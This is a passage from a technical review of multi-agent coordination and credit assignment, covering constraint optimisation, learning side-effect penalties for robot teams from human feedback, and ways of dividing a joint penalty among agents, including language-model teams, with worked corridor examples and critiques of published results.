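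DCOPs are NP-hard even if every term involves only two agents. Suppose each robot must pick one of three corridors, and two linked robots incur a penalty if they pick the same one. The total penalty can be 0 exactly when the interaction graph can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbours match, and deciding whether this is possible is NP-complete. According to *Self-Organized Polynomial-Time Coordination Graphs* (2021), approximation is also NP-hard when every pair of agents is linked, even if the guaranteed share of the best total shrinks towards zero as the number of actions grows. The paper's method therefore uses only graphs for which the best joint action can be found in polynomial time, but it allows a different graph in each state.

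Large applications usually rely on solvers that don't guarantee the optimum. *Dynamic Distributed Constraint Optimization and Metareasoning for Continual, Large-Scale Satellite Operations* (2026) uses one to schedule satellite observations. *Distributed Constraint Optimization via Online Learning and Iterative Pricing* (2026) uses a DCOP only to assign tasks to satellites. Each satellite then checks which of its tasks it can schedule, and the method raises the price of assignments that failed.

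Many of these solvers use local search. Each agent looks for a better action given its neighbours' current actions, and the agent with the largest improvement in its neighbourhood moves. In the line example, a search that starts at (1, 1, 1) stays there. *GDBA Revisited* (Deng, Wang and An, 2025) describes a search that escapes such traps by temporarily raising the cost of the terms that hold the agents there. When neither an agent nor its neighbours can improve, the agent marks each of its terms as violated with a probability that depends on how close the term's current cost is to its maximum. Each marking adds 1 to the term's modifier M, and the search multiplies the term's original cost by 1 + M. All modifiers shrink by a fixed factor in every round, so old markings fade. Neighbours share their markings so that they use the same costs.

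In the line example, let each pair's cost be 1 minus its payoff. Two agents who both choose 1 then have a cost of 0.4, and two who differ have a cost of 1. Suppose a version of the method raises only the cost of the pair's current actions, and the agents mark the term of agents 1 and 2 in two successive rounds, with a shrinking factor of 0.9. The modifier is then 0.9 × 1 + 1 = 1.9, and the cost of staying is 0.4 × (1 + 1.9) = 1.16. Switching has a cost of 1, so agent 1 switches to action 0. Agent 2 then gains by switching too, and agent 3 after that, which brings the team to (0, 0, 0).

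Deng and colleagues compared their method with the damped max-sum algorithm that Cohen, Galiki and Zivan (2020) studied in *Governing convergence of Max-sum on DCOPs through damping and splitting*. For each problem type, they ran 100 problems 20 times each, for up to 1,000 rounds per run, and compared the best solutions found.

| Type of problem | Cost compared with damped max-sum |
|---|---|
| Random graphs and scale-free networks, 120 agents | About equal or slightly lower |
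| 10 × 10 grids | 3.77–6.03% lower |
| Scheduling 20 meetings for 90 people | 5.47–9.45% lower |
| Weighted graph colouring, 120 agents | 61.24–66.30% lower |

Graph colouring is the test most like the corridor problem, since a cost arises only when neighbours make conflicting choices. The very large margin on this test is encouraging, though a percentage can exaggerate the difference when the remaining costs are small. All terms in these tests involved just two agents, so the results don't show how well the method handles a corridor that three robots share.

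### Letting agents see earlier choices

Elimination and message passing must be rerun each time the robots choose. Ding and colleagues instead give each agent a fixed rule that depends on the state and the actions certain earlier agents have just chosen. An action dependency graph has an arrow from agent j to agent i if i sees j's action before choosing its own. If every agent sees all earlier choices, a team can always reach the optimum, but the rules become very large. The tenth robot in a row would need an action for each of 5⁹ = 1,953,125 combinations of earlier actions in every state.

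Their theorem shows when fewer arrows are enough. Number the agents in the order in which they choose. Agent i must see the action of every earlier agent that shares a term with agent i or with any later agent:

N_d(i) = N_c({i, i + 1, …, n})

N_d(i) is the set of agents whose actions i sees, and N_c(S) is the set of agents outside S that share a term with a member of S. The rules are locally optimal if each agent's reply to every combination of actions it might see is the best one given the other agents' rules, even for combinations that never occur under the current rules. If the Q-value of these rules splits over the interaction graph and the formula holds, locally optimal rules are also globally optimal.

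In the line example, the formula requires agent 2 to see agent 1's action and agent 3 to see agent 2's. Suppose the joint action is (1, 1, 1), and agents 2 and 3 each copy the action they see, which is their best reply. If agent 1 switches to 0, the other two follow and the total rises from 1.2 to 2, so the rules at (1, 1, 1) were not locally optimal.

Now suppose agents 1 and 3 choose without seeing each other, and agent 2 sees both. Agent 2's best reply is 1 if both chose 1, and 0 otherwise. If the team starts at (1, 1, 1) and agent 1 alone switches to 0, agent 2 switches too but agent 3 does not, so the total falls from 1.2 to 1. The team is stuck at (1, 1, 1), even though this graph has as many arrows as the other one. If agent 2 chooses last, the formula requires agent 3 to see agent 1 as well, because agent 2 shares a term with agent 1.

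In a row of ten robots, each robot needs to see only the action of the one before it, so its rule needs only five replies per state. The order in which the robots choose matters, as it does in elimination. In a star, each outer robot needs to see only the centre robot's action if the centre chooses first, but must see the actions of all earlier outer robots if the centre chooses last. Ding and colleagues build the order from last to first, each time picking the agent that needs to see the fewest earlier actions.

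The theorem also makes learning more reliable. If the graph satisfies the formula and best replies are unique, an algorithm that improves one agent's rule at a time reaches the best joint policy after finitely many steps. The long-run Q-values must still split over the graph, which requires restrictive conditions on the environment. Ding and colleagues prove their results for pair terms and leave links among more than two agents to future work.

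Their experiments compare sparse graphs that satisfy the formula with graphs that have no arrows and graphs that have every possible arrow. In one-step games on stars, rings, trees and meshes, agents reached the optimum with both sparse and full graphs, but often got stuck without arrows. Each learning step took longer with the full graphs. In a simulation of nine traffic signals, agents with sparse or full graphs learned faster than agents without arrows, but their results were only slightly better, perhaps because each signal could observe only its own intersection.

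The third test used a battle with ten allied units in the video game StarCraft II. Ding and colleagues added arrows to QMIX, a learning method that combines single-agent values into a team value. The sparse graph improved QMIX's performance, but the full graph made it worse, possibly because larger rules need more training data. They designed the interaction graph for this game by hand, without evidence that the true Q-values split over it, so the theorem does not explain the improvement.

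## Learning subgroup penalties from feedback and acting on them

All these ways of choosing a joint action start from known subgroup terms. Robots that cause side effects don't have those terms, because their designers did not anticipate the problem. In Choudhury and colleagues' method, coordinated lexicographic Q-learning, the robots learn the penalty from human approval. "Lexicographic" means that the task has priority, so side effects matter only when choosing between actions that are about equally good for the task.

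Each robot learns the Q-values of its own task separately, which is possible because the robots' transitions and rewards are independent. The robots then practise together in a simulator, which needs a model of what people object to.

### Asking people about joint actions

A person either approves a joint action in a particular state, for a penalty of 0, or rejects it, for a fixed positive penalty k. Nobody can judge every combination of state and joint action, so a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, learns to predict the penalty for the rest.

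One way to select the questions is to draw states and joint actions at random, without repeats, until the budget runs out. This gives an unbiased sample, but it may include very few harmful combinations. Suppose each robot has 20 states and five actions, and can enter corridor A from only two states, using one action. In a random question, robot 1 enters A with probability 2/20 × 1/5 = 0.02, and robots 1 and 2 both enter with probability 0.0004. A person would have to answer about 2,500 questions for each blockage of A.

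The alternative is to show people trajectories, which are sequences of the robots' states and actions as they work. The robots generate these by mostly following their best task policies and occasionally taking a random action. If robots 1 and 2 often meet in corridor A, a few trajectories will show it. But successive states are similar, and the trajectories seldom include places the robots rarely visit.

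A single yes or no about the whole team also causes a problem that Choudhury and colleagues do not discuss. Suppose robots 1 and 2 block corridor A while robots 3 and 4 block corridor C, so the true penalty is 5 + 5 = 10. The person rejects the joint action, and the penalty is k = 5, the same as for one blocked corridor. This penalty includes an interaction term of −5 for all four robots, so it no longer splits into terms for pairs. The method needs a separate penalty for each subgroup, and Choudhury and colleagues do not explain how to get these from one answer about the whole team. Asking about each corridor separately would solve this and reduce the number of possible questions from 100 million for four robots to 10,000 for each pair.

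### How much of the task a robot may give up

A robot may choose an action to avoid side effects only if the action costs its task little enough. In state s, agent i keeps the actions

A_i(s) = {a : Q_i(s, a) ≥ max over a′ of Q_i(s, a′) − η_i}

Here Q_i is the agent's Q-value for its own task, and η_i is the most it may lose in one state. The designer sets the total slack δ_i, which determines η_i. Rustagi and Saisubramanian, who use the same kind of rule, give the conversion as η = (1 − γ)δ. An agent that loses η at every step loses η + γη + γ²η + … = η/(1 − γ) = δ in total, so its loss can never exceed its slack.

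This guarantee makes the rule very cautious. Suppose robot 1's delivery is worth 20 if it enters the corridor now and 0.95 × 20 = 19 if it waits one step. Waiting reduces the value by 1, so η must be at least 1, which requires a slack of 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. To wait even once, the robot must be allowed to lose the entire value of its task, although a single wait uses only 5% of that slack. Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion can be conservative, and their robots used much less slack than they had.

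Setting the slack for a team is also difficult because whether one agent can avoid a side effect depends on the others. An earlier method finds the best slack for a single agent, but only for side effects that the agent can avoid completely while still reaching its goal. In a team, if robot 1's only route leads through corridor A, it can't prevent a blockage on its own, but there is no blockage if robot 2 waits.

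### Learning the tables and choosing together

Each robot tells the other members of its subgroups which actions it has kept. (In the printed algorithm the robots send their full lists of actions. This is probably a slip, since the slack would then have no effect on the joint choice.) In every subgroup l, one member acts as the delegate and stores a table of Q-values for the subgroup's penalty. After each step, the delegate updates the entry for the subgroup's state and actions:

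Q_l(s_l, a_l) ← (1 − α) Q_l(s_l, a_l) + α [r_l + γ Q_l(s_l′, a_l*)]

In this formula, r_l is the penalty the subgroup has just received, s_l′ is its next state, and α is the learning rate. With α = 0.1 and no later penalties, the first blockage of corridor A raises the entry for "both enter" from 0 to 0.5. After ten blockages the entry is about 3.3, and it approaches 5.

The action a_l* is the subgroup's part of the joint action that the whole team would choose next. The team finds this joint action by running max-sum on the sum of all the tables. In a longer version of the paper, the agents minimise this sum, which fits positive penalties. Because a_l* comes from the team's choice, overlapping subgroups can't plan contradictory actions for the same robot. The split is still not exact, since robots outside the subgroup can influence the team's choice.

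The strict order of priorities can leave ties, and the published algorithm has no further step that breaks them in favour of the task. For example, if both robots may either enter or wait, the penalty is 0 when either robot enters alone and when both wait. The method treats these three joint actions as equally good, even though neither robot makes progress when both wait. Adding a tie-breaking step would be easy and might save a good deal of slack.

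### Box pushing and painting

Choudhury and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks. In one, each robot works in its own area and pushes boxes to a goal. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and slips sideways with probability 0.1. Some floors are noisy, and robots that push boxes across them at the same time incur a penalty of 10. In the other, robots paint their own areas but share narrow corridors, and the penalties are the same 5 and 10 as in the running example.

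The comparison included two simpler methods. In one, the members of a subgroup divide each penalty equally and learn separately. In the other, an oracle gives each robot an individual penalty to learn from, though Choudhury and colleagues say such penalties would be hard to obtain in practice. They averaged results over five random instances, with five training runs for each. Training took 2,000 episodes, enough for the coordinated and equal-share methods to converge.

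With six box-pushing robots, the coordinated method removed about 60% of side effects, while equal shares removed about 50%. The robots kept at least 90% of their original task value. With five painting robots, the coordinated method had an advantage only when the permitted slack was above 40% of the task value, though the robots used less than 5%.

The largest reduction, 90%, came with seven box-pushing robots. It was expensive, as the average slack used in box pushing shows:

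| Robots | Area per robot | Coordinated | Equal shares | Individual oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 × 5 | 4.1% | 6.6% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 5 × 5 | 7.3% | 7.5% | 5.2% |
| 6 | 5 × 5 | 2.6% | 9.5% | 3.7% |
| 7 | 7 × 7 | 35.9% | 45.7% | 26.4% |

Choudhury and colleagues conclude that their method works "without using much slack". This is fair for four to six robots but not for seven, which used more than a third of the slack they were allowed. That allowance was 100%, apparently of the task value. The seven robots also had larger areas, so the table does not show whether they used more slack because the team was larger or because the areas were.

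The coordinated method used less slack than equal shares in every row, though the difference is tiny for five robots. A likely reason is that a robot with an equal share can always lower its own penalty by waiting, so two robots may both wait when one would be enough. Equal shares can also spread the burden very unevenly. With four robots, one gave up 21.6% and another 0.8%, whereas the coordinated robots gave up between 0.5% and 7.1%. The oracle method usually used the least slack, but it removed fewer side effects than either of the other methods.

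These results support coordination when the designer already knows the right subgroups. Choudhury and colleagues built the split and the graph into the simulation, so the results are not evidence that the penalty splits into subgroup terms. The researchers also did not compare the sum of the learned tables with the true joint Q-values.

The experiments also used only trees, which are the easiest graphs for max-sum because it is exact on them. Choudhury and colleagues call trees with at most two links per robot sparse and trees with up to three links per robot dense, but every tree of n robots has n − 1 links. In the comparison of team sizes, the team of four robots formed a star and the larger teams formed rows. The experiments therefore did not test the method on graphs with loops or on a corridor shared by three robots.

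### How good the feedback has to be

For teams of five, Choudhury and colleagues also compared selecting questions at random with selecting them using trajectories. In box pushing, random questions worked better as the budget grew and came close to the results with perfect knowledge of the penalty, while the results with trajectories fluctuated. In the painting task, random questions were also better at first, but with larger budgets both methods removed about half of the side effects.

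The trajectories probably did worse because they came from robots that did not yet know about side effects. Once a robot starts to avoid noisy floors, it visits places that people have rarely judged. Showing people new trajectories after each policy change might correct this. Random questions may work less well in larger teams. Choudhury and colleagues proposed trajectories partly because people can't answer enough random questions when there are many agents.

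*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes a third approach, in which a single robot learns how severe its side effects are. The robot clusters similar states and selects critical states where an answer would be most informative. It also chooses the form of feedback, asking for detailed answers in only a few states and for easier ones elsewhere. A team of robots could use the same idea to focus its questions on states where two robots are close to a shared corridor, but it would need to know in advance which robots might interact.

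Choudhury and colleagues assume that feedback contains no errors, which matters a great deal when side effects are rare. In the earlier example, only about four of 10,000 random questions would show corridor A blocked. If the person wrongly rejected 5% of harmless joint actions, they would make about 500 false rejections, and most of the rejections used to train the random forest would be mistakes.

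According to a review cited in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), fewer than half of the algorithms for learning from preferences proposed between 2012 and 2024 had been tested on people other than their authors. The 2026 paper's own method, which learns from ratings, did only slightly worse with ratings from eight participants than with simulated ratings. This is encouraging, but the participants did not have to judge which combinations of robots caused harm.

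*O-MAPL* (2025) describes learning from human feedback for teams as underexplored and presents a method that learns from people's choices between pairs of recorded joint trajectories. It trains the agents' policies without first learning a reward, so there are no subgroup penalties for a designer to inspect. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (2026), a teacher gives separate preferences for each agent, and the method learns one reward per agent. This makes it clearer whom the feedback is about, but each agent's reward may still depend on the whole state and joint action, so the tables do not get smaller.

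### Learning a collision cost for every pair

The later method closest to that of Choudhury and colleagues is by Amaya-Corredor and colleagues, who learn one Q-function for the task and another for collisions. A single neural network computes both for every pair of agents, so the number of learned models does not grow with the team. The program, rather than people, gives each pair its own collision signal.

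The method has no slack. It adds the two Q-values with a weight λ, where collisions count as negative:

Q = Q_task + λ Q_cost

In an example from Amaya-Corredor and colleagues, action A has a task value of 10 and a collision value of −5, and action B has 9 and −1. With a weighted sum, the agent prefers B when the weight on the collision value, λ, is above 0.25. Under the slack rule, it would choose B if it is allowed to lose at least 1 in task value. The rules differ more when B reduces collisions only a little. If B's collision value were −4.9, the weighted sum would favour B only for λ above 10, but the slack rule would still choose it. The slack rule limits the loss in task value, and designers don't have to decide how many deliveries a blocked corridor is worth. The weighted sum avoids large losses in task value for tiny reductions in collisions, and designers can change the weight without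 retraining the network.

Amaya-Corredor and colleagues also update the tables differently. In each update, they assume that a pair will next take the joint action that is best for that pair's task. They may therefore assume that an agent in several pairs takes several different actions at once. They prove that this error disappears if no agent is in more than one pair. They expect it to be small in their experiments because collisions matter less than the task, but they do not measure it.

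Their experiments used teams of 3, 4, 6 and 10 agents that had to spread out over as many landmarks without colliding. The agents pass through each other when they collide, which keeps their movements independent. The graph links every pair, so it has loops, and the agents use damped max-sum. With three agents and λ = 0.2, they covered 46.2% of landmarks, with 0.0037 colliding pairs per step. The best coverage by any other method was 24.2%, with 0.0322 colliding pairs. (The main text gives coverage of 70–82% for three agents at moderate weights, but the full results list 17.5–47.3% for the same weights.)

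Amaya-Corredor and colleagues state that their method dominates the alternatives at every team size, meaning that it offers at least as much coverage for any given level of safety. Their full results do not bear this out for ten agents:

| Method, ten agents | Landmarks covered | Colliding pairs per step |
|---|---|---|
| Pair Q-functions, λ = 1 | 21.8% | 0.053 |
| Pair Q-functions, λ = 2 | 12.2% | 0.034 |
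| MAPPO, a policy-learning method without pair terms | 17.4% | 0.039 |

MAPPO's result lies between the other two, and no tested value of λ gives both higher coverage and fewer collisions. This ranking is uncertain because the figures are averages over only two random seeds, but the advantage for three and four agents is much clearer.

At λ = 1, the number of colliding pairs per step rises about fifteenfold between three and ten agents, but the rate for each pair stays between 0.0011 and 0.0019. This suggests that the learned pair terms still work in larger teams. But the agents in larger teams are smaller, which makes collisions easier to avoid. A designer who cares about total harm also has to look at the total number of collisions, which rises with the number of pairs.

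### Changing subgroups and larger teams

In a real warehouse, the subgroups may change. Robot 1 may share a corridor with robot 2 in the morning and with robot 7 in the afternoon. Choudhury and colleagues leave this case to future work. Linking every pair of robots covers such changes but creates many loops.

Some methods developed for task rewards regroup agents as they act. *Heterogeneous Information-Bottleneck Coordination Graphs for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes one such method. In a simulated battle with 64 agents, it grouped agents by their flank of the battlefield without any instruction to use location, and the groups changed in size as agents dropped out. A similar method could track which robots are near the same corridor. But agents that are useful to each other in a task are not necessarily the ones that cause harm together, so the method would have to learn its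 groups from the penalty.

Team size is another obstacle. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2025) argue that the coordinated method does not scale because distributed constraint optimisation is intractable for large problems. It is intractable on large graphs with many loops, but not on the trees that Choudhury and colleagues used. Rustagi and Saisubramanian avoid the joint choice by giving each robot its own penalty, and they ran simulations with up to 100 agents.

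*SafeDiSTL* (2026) also turns a joint safety constraint into costs for individual agents. One predictor estimates each agent's future costs from what that agent observes, and another estimates the team's average. Training includes a consistency penalty, but the design doesn't guarantee that the individual predictions split the joint cost exactly.

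## Dividing a joint penalty among individual agents

Subgroup terms keep the tables small, but robots that share a term still have to choose their actions together at every step. A robot can plan alone if it has a separate penalty that depends only on its own state and action. Its problem is then an ordinary single-agent one with two objectives, its delivery and its penalty. The designer must decide how much of the harm from a blocked corridor to assign to each robot.

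### Four rules for one corridor

Suppose a team has three robots, and the penalty is 10 whenever two or more of them are in the corridor. Dividing the penalty equally gives each robot a share of about 3.33, even if it stayed outside.

Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, compare the actual outcome with the outcome if one agent had been absent. If absence means waiting outside, robot i's charge is

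D_i = R_N(s, a) − R_N(s, a with robot i waiting)

Most researchers now call this a difference reward. Wolpert and Tumer call it the wonderful life utility, after Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life*. Each agent's penalty is the amount by which the joint penalty would fall if that agent left. With two robots inside, the joint penalty would fall from 10 to 0 if either left, so each is assigned a penalty of 10, and the individual penalties add up to 20. With three inside, two would remain if any one left and the joint penalty would stay at 10, so each is assigned 0.

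A robot's Shapley value is the increase in the penalty when it enters, averaged over all possible orders in which the robots could enter one at a time. In the corridor, the second robot to enter causes the whole increase. With two robots inside, each comes second in half of the orders, so its share is 5. With three, each comes second in a third of the orders, so its share is 3.33.

The Shapley value has a simple connection to the interactions m(T) from the algebraic test. Czarnecki, Korniak and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value*, derive it from Shapley's four conditions: the charges add up to the total, an agent that never makes a difference pays nothing, interchangeable agents pay the same, and the charges for a sum of two penalties are the sums of the separate charges. Take a penalty that consists of a single interaction. Robots outside T make no difference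 to it, and the members of T are interchangeable, so each member pays m(T)/|T|. Every penalty is a sum of interactions, so in general robot i pays

Sh_i = Σ_{T containing i} m(T)/|T|

The Shapley value divides each interaction equally among its members. With three robots in the corridor, each pair has an interaction of 10 and the triple has an interaction of −20, so each robot's share of the penalty is 5 + 5 − 6.67 = 3.33.

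Rustagi and Saisubramanian call their rule RECON, short for Reward Estimation using Counterfactual Neighbors. It scores each robot by how much lower it could have made the penalty, then scales the scores so that they add up to the joint penalty:

b_i(s) = ½ × [R* + ε + R_N(s) − min R_N(s′)]

B_i(s) = R_N(s) × b_i(s) / Σ_j b_j(s)

R* is the largest possible joint penalty, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The minimum is taken over the reachable states s′ that differ from s only in features that robot i controls and that matter for the side effect, such as the size of its shelf. Suppose two robots block the corridor, and either of them could have prevented this but a bystander could not. If R* is 10, the two robots score ½ × (10 + 10) = 10 each and the bystander scores ½ × (10 + 0) = 5. Their shares of the penalty are 4, 4 and 2.

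| | Equal shares | Difference rewards | Shapley value | RECON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two inside, one bystander | 3.33 each | 10, 10, 0 | 5, 5, 0 | 4, 4, 2 |
| Three inside | 3.33 each | 0 each | 3.33 each | 3.33 each |

The bystander receives part of the penalty because every robot's score includes R*. Scores always lie between R*/2 and R*, apart from ε, so no robot's share is ever more than about twice another's. This becomes a serious problem in larger teams. If two robots out of 25 block the corridor, each receives a penalty of 0.74, while the 23 bystanders together receive 8.5 of the total 10. The differences between shares also shrink if a much worse penalty is possible elsewhere in the warehouse. With R* at 100, the shares of 4, 4 and 2 become 3.44, 3.44 and 3.13.

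Removing R* from the formula would solve this when two robots are in the corridor. But with three in the corridor, no robot can lower the penalty alone, so all scores would be 0 except for ε, and a bystander would again get as large a share of the penalty as the robots inside.

### Adding up and giving the right incentive

The charges from difference rewards don't add up to the joint penalty, but they still give each robot the right incentive. Wolpert and Tumer call a system factored if any change by one agent improves that agent's own score exactly when it improves the total. Difference rewards have this property because the second term in D_i doesn't depend on what robot i actually did, so a change in its action changes D_i and the joint penalty by the same amount. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* gives the general rule that one can subtract from the total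 any quantity that doesn't depend on the agent's own move.

Giving every robot the full joint penalty would also be factored. But robot 1's penalty would then depend on events in corridors it never uses, which makes it hard for robot 1 to learn what its own actions do. Subtracting the second term removes much of this noise.

Charges that do add up to the total can still give agents the wrong incentive. In an example from Wolpert and Tumer, six drivers each bear their own travel cost, so the individual costs add up to the total by definition. With two routes available, each driver's cost is 83. After a new link road opens, the drivers each choose their lowest-cost route and end up with a cost of 92. If one of them switched from the link to an old route, that driver's cost would rise from 92 to 93, but the total would fall from 552 to 524. A difference reward would credit the driver with the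 saving of 28. In simulated data networks, the cost per packet was up to 32% higher when each packet took its own lowest-cost path than when routing was based on estimated difference rewards.

The same thing can happen in the warehouse. Suppose robot 2 must use either corridor A, where it would block robot 1 and cause a penalty of 5, or corridor B, where it would be the third robot and cause a penalty of 6. If the robots in each corridor split the penalty equally, robot 2's share is 2.5 in A and 2 in B, so it chooses B, the more harmful option. The Shapley value gives the same shares. Difference rewards give robot 2 the full penalty of 5 or 6, so it chooses A.

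Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, prove that this conflict is unavoidable. They measure how much each group of agents could have improved the outcome by changing its policies while the others kept theirs. No rule based on the agents' policies can meet all of these conditions:

- The charges add up to the total loss.
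- Agents with equal effects pay the same.
- Agents who make no difference pay nothing.
- An agent never pays more for a policy that is at least as good for the team.

Dividing the whole penalty equally among a fixed team violates only the third condition. The Shapley value violates the fourth, and difference rewards violate the first. RECON violates the third because it penalizes bystanders. It also violates the fourth, since a robot's share rises from 2 to 3.33 when it joins two others in a blocked corridor, although the total penalty stays at 10.

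The fourth condition is not always desirable, though. When three robots are in the corridor, difference rewards give none of them a reason to leave, because one robot leaving doesn't reduce the joint penalty. Under the Shapley value, a robot that leaves reduces its own penalty by 3.33, so all three have a reason to leave. Triantafyllou and colleagues found the same weakness in a simulation with four agents. They tested a rule that penalizes each agent by the improvement it could have made alone. When any one agent could have fixed the outcome, the penalties added up to more than the loss, and when two agents had to change together, no agent was penalized. Under the Shapley value, the penalties always added up to exactly the loss.

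Their own compromise, average participation, divides each group's possible improvement among the members who can make a difference, then averages each member's share over all groups. The resulting shares never add up to more than the total penalty, but they may add up to much less. With three robots in the corridor, they add up to only 5.7 of the 10.

A penalty that splits into subgroup terms makes both difference rewards and the Shapley value easier to compute. In a difference reward, every term that doesn't involve robot i cancels, so robot 1 needs to know only about corridor A. For the Shapley value, we can calculate each term separately. With ten robots in a row that each enter or wait, this takes four evaluations for each of the nine pairs, or 36, compared with 1,024 for the whole team. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* uses a related simplification, in which agents that affect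 nearly the same part of the system form a "subworld" and pursue nearly the same goal.

RECON divides by the sum of the whole team's scores, so it doesn't separate in this way. A designer could apply it to each corridor separately, so that robots elsewhere in the warehouse wouldn't share in that corridor's penalty.

### How RECON works in practice

The full method has four steps. Each robot first plans by considering only its own task, producing what Rustagi and Saisubramanian call its naive policy. A central monitor then calculates the joint penalty for these policies, using a penalty function that designers provide or the monitor learns from human feedback. If the penalty exceeds a set tolerance, a second central component uses the blame formula to divide it among the robots. Finally, the robots replan separately, putting their tasks first and using any permitted slack to lower their own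 penalties.

The blame values come from the naive policies, so they may not cover situations that arise once the robots change their behaviour. Rustagi and Saisubramanian therefore train a model to predict a robot's penalty in new states from a few features, such as shelf size and whether the robot is in a corridor. They also train one version on the counterfactual states used to calculate blame.

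The tests of RECON used the warehouse and two other simulated domains. In one, underwater robots carry chemical samples that can damage coral if several robots pass close to it. In the other, kitchen robots must keep ingredients away from smelly bins. Each domain had five test layouts and up to 100 robots. When half of the robots replanned, RECON and its variants consistently reduced side effects more than the baselines did.

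In a separate test with 25 robots, the researchers varied how many robots replanned, starting with the most heavily blamed. Side effects fell considerably even when only some of the robots replanned. This fits the corridor example, where two robots block the corridor and rerouting one of them clears it.

For 100 robots, the average run times in minutes were:

| Domain | Considerate reward | Difference rewards | RECON | RECON with prediction and counterfactual data |
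|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater | 1.1 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| Kitchen | 121.3 | 174.4 | 205.1 | 288 |
| Warehouse | 9.1 | 10.0 | 12.4 | 19.0 |

Rustagi and Saisubramanian adapted considerate reward, a method from earlier work, for several agents acting at once. It gives each robot a weighted sum of its own task reward and a term for the part of the joint penalty that falls on others. It is the fastest method because each robot treats the others as part of its environment. Run times grew roughly in proportion to the number of robots, so RECON is practical for large teams, although runs in the kitchen took more than three hours.

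The researchers also ran the underwater task indoors with two small wheeled robots, on a map where the robots could not avoid side effects completely. The robots were in side-effect states for the following shares of the time:

| Method | Side-effect states |
|---|---|
| Naive policy | 40.3% |
| Difference rewards | 38.9% |
| Considerate reward | 46.8% |
| RECON with prediction and counterfactual data | 10.3% |

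The standard deviations were between 4.8 and 6.7 percentage points, so RECON's advantage is clear. Rustagi and Saisubramanian attribute the poor result of considerate reward to each robot becoming less cautious when the team is small and the joint penalty is lower.

This experiment doesn't show that the blame formula itself is better than difference rewards. The version of RECON on the physical robots also predicted penalties for unseen states, which the baselines, as described, did not. The difference-reward baseline also departs from the usual definition, because its printed formula subtracts the largest penalty the robot could have caused instead of the penalty that would have occurred without the robot. If penalties are written as positive numbers, two robots that block the corridor each get a penalty of 0, and a robot that stays out of an occupied corridor gets a reward of 10. This still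 gives the right incentive in any one joint situation, but the values may behave differently when each robot has to store them by its own state alone.

### One local state, many joint states

RECON calculates blame for a joint state but stores it as a penalty for one robot's local state. The same local state occurs in many joint states. For example, robot 1 may be in the corridor with a large shelf, with or without robot 2 there. In a team of two, robot 1's blame is 5 if robot 2 is there and 0 if it isn't. The table has a single entry for both cases, and Rustagi and Saisubramanian do not explain how to combine the values. As written, their algorithm overwrites the entry each time, so only the last value remains. An average would depend on how often the robots meet. If robot 2 is there a tenth of the time, the entry would be 0.5.

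No single number solves this problem. If the entry is positive, robot 1 avoids the corridor whenever its slack allows, even when the corridor is empty. If it is 0, robot 1 has no reason to avoid the corridor when robot 2 is inside. Robot 1's state could include robot 2's position, but robot 1 would then need a model of robot 2 to plan.

The penalty in the simulations also conflicts with the assumption that a lone robot does negligible harm. This penalty is a sum of terms of the form

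β × ln(αk + 1)

where k is the number of robots with a given feature value, such as a large shelf, and α and β are positive constants. With α = 1 and β = 10, this is the logarithmic penalty tested earlier: one robot alone causes 6.9, and two cause 11.0. Changing the constants can't remove the problem, because the curve starts at 0 and gets flatter, so one robot always causes at least half the penalty of two.

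The logarithm is a reasonable model of harm that levels off as more robots arrive. But it makes the tests easier for individual penalties, since each robot can greatly reduce harm by avoiding harmful states, regardless of what the others do. The same applies to the physical experiment, in which the robots received a penalty when one or both were in a marked state. A threshold penalty, under which a lone robot does no harm, would be a harder test and closer to the blocked corridor that motivates the method.

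The Shapley value would also have been practical with this logarithmic penalty, because k robots with the same feature value are interchangeable and each is assigned 1/k of the term. Rustagi and Saisubramanian classify the Shapley value as unscalable because it generally requires evaluating every combination of robots, but this symmetry makes that unnecessary. If ten robots cause a penalty of 24.0, the Shapley value assigns 2.4 to each. Difference rewards would assign only 0.95 to each, because removing one of ten robots hardly changes the total.

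Rustagi and Saisubramanian gave up optimising over subgroups so that their method would scale, but as a result the robots can't respond to one another. A subgroup term lets robot 1 enter the corridor when robot 2 waits, and they can swap roles next time. With individual penalties, the designer can have only robot 1 replan, but then it keeps avoiding the corridor even when robot 2 is far away. The experiments did not include the coordinated Q-learning method, so it is unclear how much the robots' inability to respond to one another adds to the side effects or the slack.

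### Credit in teams of language models

Designers face the same problem when several language-model agents work on a task and only the final result is scored. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) compares three ways of rewarding agents that search documents for contradictions. If each agent is rewarded for its own success, two agents that report the same finding both get full credit. If all agents receive the team's reward, an agent that made only wrong claims gets as much as the others. The Shapley value divides credit for the shared finding and assigns the penalty for each wrong claim to the agent that made it. Training an agent on its own success more than doubled its accuracy when it worked alone, but groups of these agents did worse than groups of untrained agents.

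*Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem that arose with the three robots in the corridor. It treats several answers from one model as a team and rewards the team for finding different correct lines of reasoning. If three answers use the same reasoning, removing any one of them changes little, so difference rewards give each of them almost no credit. The paper calls this mutual masking and replaces difference rewards with the Shapley value. The value of M identical correct answers is ln(1 + ηM), where η is a constant, and each answer receives 1/M of it. This is the same calculation as for the robots with a logarithmic penalty. With a four-billion-parameter model, the method averaged 8.0 points higher across five mathematics benchmarks than DAPO, which rewards each answer separately.

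Masking can also affect methods presented as approximations of the Shapley value. One, from *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), calculates an agent's credit by removing that agent from a run and comparing the scores. This is a difference reward, so agents with interchangeable contributions may all receive no credit.

However, difference rewards worked better than Shapley-style credit in *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026), because Shapley-style credit tended to reward agents for reviewing and agreeing with others, which had little influence on the decisive steps. According to *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), evaluating many groups of agents often takes too much computation, and the usual assumptions of value decomposition are hard to justify for language because the effect of a message depends so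 much on context.

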